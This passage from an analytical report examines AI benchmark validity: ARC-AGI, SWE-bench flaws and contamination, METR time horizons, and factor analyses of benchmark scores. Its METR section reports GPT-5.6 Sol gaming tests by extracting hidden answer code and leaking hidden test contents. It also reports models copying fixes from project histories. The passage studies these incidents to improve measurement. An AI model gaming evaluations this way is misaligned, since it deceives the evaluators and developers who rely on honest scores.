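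The argument that the foundation moves the goalposts rests on how it chooses tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's own technical report, says that every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way can keep scores low at each release, however much models have improved. A score of 0.50% at release is therefore partly a product of the selection, and is weak evidence of how far models were from human intelligence in general. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", in which case no score on any one version could show that the gap had closed.

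The property being tested has also changed. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can set its own goals, whereas the 2019 definition treated the goal as given and did not explain why a system would pursue it. Testing goal-setting may be sensible, but it is an addition to the definition.

Both sides seem right about different parts of the series. The new scoring and the more distinct hidden games are refinements. Selecting tasks because models fail them makes the initial score uninformative, but the later rise still shows that the models or their training have changed.

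Chollet proposed in 2019 to check whether systems that solve ARC are useful across a range of real tasks, and neither practice does this. The foundation notes that ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, and that such models went on to power successful coding tools. This single episode doesn't show that models with higher ARC scores are generally more useful. For the next version, the foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few people could do well at either without training, so it would be hard to keep the rule that the tasks must be easy for humans.

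## Software benchmarks and the length of task an AI can complete

Programmers keep public records of bugs and their fixes, which makes it easier to test AI realistically on software than on most other kinds of work. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, draws on those records, and its name implies that it measures software engineering (SWE). A model receives the code of a real project from before a particular bug was fixed, along with the original bug report, and has to fix the bug.

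OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. All the items come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each item comes with tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model can't see the tests, and it gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

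SWE-bench tasks are much closer to paid work than word problems or coloured-grid puzzles are, but they cover only part of software engineering. Each task begins after somebody has found the bug and described it. Engineers also decide what to build, review one another's code and maintain it for years.

Some of the original SWE-bench items were impossible or unfair, often because the tests required things that the issue report didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of the items, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

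### What the audits found

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description doesn't mention. One description covers a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix that corrected three.

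The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI selected, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where one would expect to find tests that reject correct work. This selection will have missed many tests that accept incorrect work, because models tend to pass those. Epoch AI estimated that only 5 to 10% of items in the full set were flawed, partly because each project's maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. But their acceptance shows only that a fix was good, not that its tests match the description the model receives.

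OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't mention, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. For certain items, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description, which shows that all three had seen some of the items in training. OpenAI concluded that better scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This is plausible, but the examples don't show how many points the exposure added.

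OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

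The flaws in the two benchmarks do not all push scores the same way:

| Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests accept only one way of writing the solution | Lowers it |
| Tests require something the description leaves out | Lowers it, unless the model guesses or remembers the requirement |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | Lowers it |
| Tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes | Raises it |
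| The model saw the fix in training | Raises it |
| The model finds the fix in the project's stored history | Raises it |

If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, that model must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are legitimate, since a model can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Others probably come from lenient tests, which the human reviewers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for these flaws, because each affects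 some models more than others.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even a fair set of tests is a proxy for whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch (a proposed change to the code). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

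They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reported every result as a share of this human baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR found weaker evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but that difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

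Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, although they had passed every test, so their scores were wrong. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark does not test for these faults, even though an engineer's job includes writing code that colleagues can maintain. The models may still be able to write such code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore says that it has not shown a limit on the models' capability, and that better prompting might solve many of these problems.

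One of METR's checks seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one issue. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%, and METR drew on only three of the 12 projects. The check also misses tests that would reject a correct patch if the model's own patch was wrong.

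### What happens when developers use the tools

If SWE-bench scores measure an ability to do software engineering, people who use high-scoring models should produce more software. The criterion evidence for this is mixed. In early 2025, when the best models could resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval that also included zero.

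The later trial probably understates the benefit, because some developers left out of the experiment the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much they get done.

The largest field study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measures the output of more than 100,000 developers using their records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active on the same date a year earlier, then compares how their output changed over the following 30 weeks. Non-adopters from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because some may have used AI privately.

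The main measure of activity is the commit, a saved bundle of related changes. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect shrank as the output came closer to a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, lines of code rose about 17-fold, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. New apps became more common in the big app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

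Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair, because the first figure includes agents that work alone, which can't publish releases and are left out of the second. Without them the comparison is about 140% against 30%, still a large gap. The researchers also can't rule out that developers adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the AI agents did.

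Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work such as review, and neither is a good substitute for the other. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort stays fixed, the next stage grows by a factor of

[*w* × *A*⁻³ + (1 − *w*)]^(−1/3),

where *w* is the weight of the earlier stage's output. (The exponents follow from their estimate of how poorly the two inputs substitute for each other.) Suppose that *w* is one half. Multiplying the code by 2.8 then raises the next stage's output by 24%, and multiplying it without limit raises that output by only 26%. On this model, releases barely register an improvement in a tool that already writes plenty of code.

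But bottlenecks may reflect what AI cannot do. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says that some of them are technical tasks that people have to complete because AI isn't good at them. If so, the modest rise in releases is partly evidence about AI's capability in the parts of software engineering that SWE-bench leaves out.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company, where the technology chief had set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (changes submitted for review) that each engineer got merged. The company reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with further use. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger than before, which is some evidence that developers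 did not inflate the count to meet the target. Each reviewer's load doubled, and more human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat.

The gain at this firm was mostly in newer code, with very little in old code. Most of SWE-bench's projects are old too, but they are public and well known, so models have probably seen much of their code. Results also depend on who uses the tool. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in a study of 30 million contributions, the gains went to experienced programmers, while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least *active* ones. These field studies support the claim that high-scoring models can do useful programming, but they can't show that a model with twice the score is twice as useful, since reviewers,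 old code and the user's skill all affect the outcome.

### From a score to a length of time

A percentage on SWE-bench is hard to compare with one on any other benchmark, and it can't exceed 100%. In 2025 METR proposed measuring models in human working time instead. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

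The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, and one way to write it is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, but it might finish them in ten minutes.

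Suppose that two models both have a horizon of four hours, but one has a steeper curve than the other:

| Human time for the task | Success, *b* = 1 | Success, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is one hour for the first model and 15 minutes for the second, although both have the same 50% horizon. METR's original results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet resembled the steeper curve in slope, with a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for someone who can easily check its work, but someone who can't may need 99% reliability, which the model with the steeper curve reaches only for tasks of about two and a half minutes.

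All this assumes that the tasks people take longer on are also harder for models. There are exceptions, such as renaming a variable consistently across a thousand files, which is slow for a person working by hand but trivial for a program. In METR's 2025 data, however, the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success. This is good evidence that the assumption roughly holds within that set of tasks.

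It is less clear whose time should define a task's length. When METR compared people on real issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor an hour could take a maintainer about three to twelve minutes. METR's times come mostly from people new to the code, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do the work an expert would do in an hour on a familiar project.

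### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't settle on a figure. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests.

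| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval effectively has no upper limit.

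Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with skill at finding loopholes, a real ability but not the one the tasks were meant to test. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have just found cheating easier. In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model that reads the answer from a hidden file hasn't tried to solve the problem, so the attempt is evidence of neither success nor failure. Discarding it therefore seems the most principled choice, but doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Better evidence would require new runs with the loopholes closed. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so part of the problem may lie in the test.

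The shortage of long tasks makes every treatment less certain. If the longest tasks take a person about a day, METR cannot observe success falling to 50% at 71 hours and has to extend the curve beyond its data. If a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, for example, its horizon is 32 hours with *b* = 1 but 128 hours with *b* = 0.5. METR considers figures above about 16 hours unreliable for this reason. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. More long tasks would help, but somebody has to design each one, and a proper human baseline requires paying skilled people to spend days on it.

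METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, one of the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. It concluded that the model could not, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR does not seem to have published a horizon for any later model, including GPT-6 Astra.

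### The trend and the single figure

METR's best defence of the measure applies to the trend more than to any one model. If the people it timed were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still grow at the same rate. When METR introduced the measure, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A tenfold error is a little over three doublings, so METR argued that this would shift its forecasts by only about two years.

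This works for errors that affect all models alike. Cheating does not affect them alike, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than its predecessors, and the shortage of long tasks distorts only the figures for the newest models. A chart could show horizons growing faster or levelling off in 2026 purely because of how its makers scored a few dozen attempts. The trend up to early 2026 is more reliable, because the tasks were still long enough to test the models.

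A more serious criticism is that the scale makes it easy to read "11 hours" as 11 hours of any software work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas engineers spend much of their day on vague requests and other people's code. The maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches suggest how much this could matter. Suppose that reviewers rejected half of a model's passing solutions at every task length. Its success rate would be below 50% even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 50% horizon. Reviewers would probably reject fewer of the short solutions, and a model that could revise its work after feedback would do better. But the horizon for work that colleagues would accept could still be far shorter than the published one. To find out, METR would have to replace automatic scoring with human review on its own tasks.

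## Whether differently named benchmarks measure different things

AI companies usually publish separate scores for reasoning, knowledge, coding and safety, which implies that the scores measure different properties. But if the same models score highest on every benchmark, one general ability might explain all the scores, and a high score on a reasoning benchmark wouldn't be evidence of reasoning in particular. To tell whether the benchmarks measure different properties, researchers need the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske described. They have only recently begun to collect it for language models on a large scale.

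### How designers support the names they choose

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers justify the names of their benchmarks. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about its definition of the property being measured, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

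Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, but this count is generous because it includes designers who merely suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About two in five reused material from existing benchmarks, and two benchmarks that share questions will tend to produce similar results whatever they measure.

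These percentages are rough because deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with two answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that companies build for themselves.

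### Ranking 53 models on 48 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks' results agreed. They first sorted the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, which gave four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

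They then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended on how well models followed formatting instructions. For example, the prompt for one benchmark asked for a single word, but for 52 of its 1,000 questions the correct answer was a two-word route such as "west north". 47 of the 53 models got all of those questions wrong.

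Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but they did not. Summarization did separate from the other capabilities. Among the other benchmarks, those with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than those with different labels.

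Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if the models succeed on them for different reasons, so the researchers also examined individual answers. They used the simplest version of item response theory, in which each model has one hidden trait and each item has one difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − trait)).

They fitted this formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single trait per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. Suppose a model's trait is 2 on one benchmark and 0 on the other, and every item has difficulty 0. With separate traits, the formula predicts 88% correct on the first and 50% on the second. With a shared trait of 1, it predicts 73% on both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

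The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them. They used AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table shows the average improvement in AUC when each benchmark had its own trait.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
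| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assigning separate traits to two benchmarks helped slightly more when both tested reasoning than when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. This is consistent with the rankings, and Desai and colleagues conclude that benchmarks labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not measure distinguishable concepts.

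The labels may be part of the problem. The reasoning group includes GSM8K's school word problems, a test of everyday common sense, and a test of matching database records that describe the same thing. If "reasoning" covers several unrelated skills, reasoning benchmarks would agree poorly with one another even if each measured a real skill. The researchers acknowledge that many of their labels are broad because benchmark designers describe what they measure so loosely.

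The test procedure could also have hidden a difference. Models were told to give only the final answer on all the reasoning benchmarks except GSM8K. Most of them could not reason privately before answering, so they could not work through a law-school logic puzzle or a competition mathematics problem. Written working had made a large difference in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment with GSM8K, so reasoning might separate from knowledge more clearly if models could write out their working.

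### Safety benchmarks that share a name

The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Many with the same label ranked the models quite differently, and some rankings for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe text were unrelated or even reversed. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" can cover several things. One of the fairness benchmarks penalises a model for treating demographic groups differently, while another rewards it for doing so when that is appropriate, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other with both scores being accurate.

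Benchmark design explained much of the agreement that did exist. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. A benchmark's gender score agreed far better with its own race score than with gender scores from other benchmarks, the opposite of what would be expected if the two scores measured different kinds of bias. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same demographic target.

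The researchers also tested how answer format affected correlations between the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They distinguished multiple choice, free answers that must match a stored answer, and free answers that another language model grades. They then used shared format and shared concept to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for shared concept. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for shared format rose to 0.526, and shared concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

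This comparison is weaker than it looks, because format and concept overlap almost completely. Only its refusal benchmarks used a language model as grader, and all but one of them did. The apparent effect of grading could therefore come largely from the difference between refusing a request and solving a problem. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, which suggests that format has an effect. But when the researchers analyzed individual answers, they still had to model this test with a different trait from the reasoning tests it most resembled. The comparison of gender and race scores is better evidence that design matters, because all its scores come from bias benchmarks.

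### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is the clearest case of a misleading name. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The options are John, Maria and "Not answerable". The last is correct because the passage doesn't indicate who is strong. A model may choose John because of a stereotype about men or because it failed to notice that the passage doesn't answer the question, and either mistake lowers the accuracy score by the same amount.

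An earlier study of other models had found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated with reasoning scores. Desai and colleagues therefore tested whether models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average strength of the correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

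BBQ may still be useful for detecting bias, because the other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that they make a weak standard of comparison. A tester could also check whether a model's mistakes follow the stereotype. Across many such items, a merely careless model should choose Maria about as often as John, while a biased one should more often choose the person who fits the stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score, but AI companies more often report accuracy. BBQ accuracy was the only bias result the researchers found among the benchmarks in the announcements of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that reports higher BBQ accuracy may therefore have made its model better at reading the question without making it less prejudiced.

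The same test revealed a different problem with a fairness benchmark in the DecodingTrust set. Models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age, education and other details, and score worse if the predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may predict larger differences and so score worse. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on this one, and that relationship was stronger than the one between its rankings and those of other bias benchmarks.

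BBQ and DecodingTrust are examples of a wider pattern. Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* (2024) that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general capability. A company could therefore announce progress on safety when it had only made its model more capable. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were, on average, more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks of other safety concepts, but only by 0.04.

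The more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. This is unsurprising for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, an unsafe-behaviour test of hazardous scientific knowledge, because correct answers count against the model. But refusals also affect the score. The researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. A low score could therefore reflect either a lack of knowledge or frequent refusals.

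### Why over-refusal passed

Over-refusal benchmarks have measured something that other benchmarks miss. A refusal benchmark presents harmful requests and rewards a model for turning them down, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks. An over-refusal benchmark presents harmless requests that might sound dangerous and penalises the model for refusing them. Its designers need to show that the score doesn't just measure refusal or general capability again.

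Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, was far more closely related to other over-refusal tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Whether refusal and over-refusal are separate properties is less clear. A single tendency towards caution would raise one score and lower the other. The table shows a large gain from using separate traits, but this doesn't rule out a single tendency, because the one-trait formula can represent only scores that rise together. Even if there is only one tendency, the over-refusal test is useful, because the refusal score alone wouldn't distinguish an excessively cautious model from one that refuses only harmful requests.

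### How factor analysis looks for a general ability

Comparing benchmarks in pairs doesn't reveal how many abilities lie behind a large set of them. Psychologists use factor analysis for this. The method assumes that a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, explain why test scores go together. With one factor, the model is

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder covers everything specific to that test, such as its wording and format. If all scores have the same average and spread, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

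Suppose four tests have loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6 on a common factor. The first two should correlate at .72 and the last two at .42. If the last two actually correlate at .70, while all the other correlations are as expected, those two tests share something that the common factor doesn't explain, and the analyst adds a second factor. In practice the analyst knows only the correlations and estimates the loadings from them.

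Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. A common rule is to run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the factors that account for more variation than chance would produce. Other rules keep more factors. Studies of language models have reported between one and eight factors, partly because they used different rules, so these counts reflect the method as much as the models.

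People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have used this since 1904 to argue for a general factor of intelligence. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in 591 language models from a public leaderboard, as Kearns recounts. They tried to group the benchmarks according to a theory of human abilities, with separate factors for abilities such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, but this grouping did not fit the scores acceptably. They settled on a general factor that strongly affected every benchmark, which they called "Artificial General Ability", and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

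Factor analysis shows that the scores move together, but the analyst has to decide why and name the factor accordingly. A general problem-solving ability would produce such a factor, and so would anything else that raises all the scores at once.

### Adjusting for model size and release date

Kearns argues that the general factor largely reflects model size, which is not itself an ability. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was .64. It fell to .48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict, so size explained some of the agreement between tasks but left much of it unexplained.

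An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns then fitted his own statistical model, in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. This produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning (as in sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size.

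Kearns's own comparisons suggest a different cause. When he used the S-shaped curve without including size in his model, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. The curve is a sensible choice, since scores can't rise above 100% and a weak model can still guess. But this comparison shows that a general factor can appear or disappear depending on the assumed shape of the scores. His model also predicted scores on left-out tasks with less error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

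*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for release date rather than model size, because companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret. It used a July 2026 leaderboard to test whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that academic tests miss. One of them, GDPval, consists of tasks modelled on professional jobs. Only 96 leaderboard entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and some of those were the same model with different settings.

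The twelve benchmarks agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of .79. Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, and release date predicted about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of release date cut the factor's share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true drop could have been zero.

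Two tests then gave different results for the economic benchmarks. In the structural test, they did not form a factor of their own after the adjustment for date, since the rule based on random numbers kept only one factor. The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, while three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically significant gain.

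The two results are compatible because, with so few models, a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect than a second factor, which has to be large before anyone can distinguish it from chance. Zhu recommends that benchmark designers run both tests and say which one their benchmark passed.

However, the predictive result does not show that the economic benchmarks are special. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than an average did, so the whole set seems to contain more than one dimension. The three factors' advantage held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test of whether academic scores already contain the same information.

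### Why the scores rise together

One explanation for these results is that the names mark no real difference, and that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks both measure a single general ability. The close agreement between rankings supports this. But it implies that nobody could raise one score much without raising the others, and that is hard to believe. In the TinyGSM study, training on artificial word problems raised a small model's GSM8K score by more than 20 points, and it surely didn't teach the model a comparable amount of medicine. Kearns's tasks also varied a great deal in how well they agreed. Two tasks about recalling details from lists correlated at .93, while a task about sport and one about working out who is lying correlated at .11. (Tasks on which most models are guessing would also correlate weakly, so low figures alone don't prove that abilities are separate.)

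The abilities may instead be different but improve together. Reading and arithmetic are different skills, but among children aged five to fifteen, scores on both rise together because both improve with age. Similarly, developers tend to improve many abilities at once when they build a larger model or train it on better data. The adjustments for size and date fit this explanation, since each reduced the agreement, at least on the point estimates. Neither removed it, but size and date are crude measures of everything developers change between models.

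The available models may also be too alike in their strengths to show whether the benchmarks measure different things. Nearly all use the same basic design and learn from large amounts of internet text, and Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Few are specialists, but models differ enormously in overall strength. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide can hide real differences between abilities.

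The correlation between two tests depends partly on how much the tested models vary in overall strength, even when the skills being tested stay equally distinct. Suppose that a model's score on any test is its overall strength plus one separate skill, that the skills are unrelated to each other and to overall strength, and that the tests are perfectly accurate. If the standard deviation of overall strength is three times that of each skill, tests of two different skills will correlate at .90. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation will be .50, and if the models all have the same overall strength, it will be zero.

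It seems most plausible that some abilities are distinct but improve together, though this is hard to confirm without more specialist models. The broad labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" may still be poor names for those abilities. Until someone shows otherwise, a higher reasoning score is good evidence that a model improved, but weak evidence that its reasoning in particular did.

Statistical adjustment can only partly help. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the effect of general ability from every benchmark, then checking whether those with the same name still agree. This would improve on their own comparison, which doesn't account for general ability. But the subtraction might also remove some of the ability being studied, if reasoning contributes to general ability. Zhu's adjustment has the same weakness, because removing the effect of date also removes some of the real improvement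 in newer models.

An experiment would separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers could train some copies of a model only on mathematical problems and others only on medical facts. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure the same thing, either kind of training should raise both scores by similar amounts. If they measure distinct abilities, mathematical training should mainly raise reasoning scores, and medical training should mainly raise knowledge scores. Model size and starting point could not explain the result because they would be the same for every copy. The experiment would also provide specialized models, which leaderboards lack. Researchers would have to test each ability in several formats, since a copy trained on multiple-choice medical questions might only get better at multiple choice.

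## How safety frameworks turn a feared capability into a threshold

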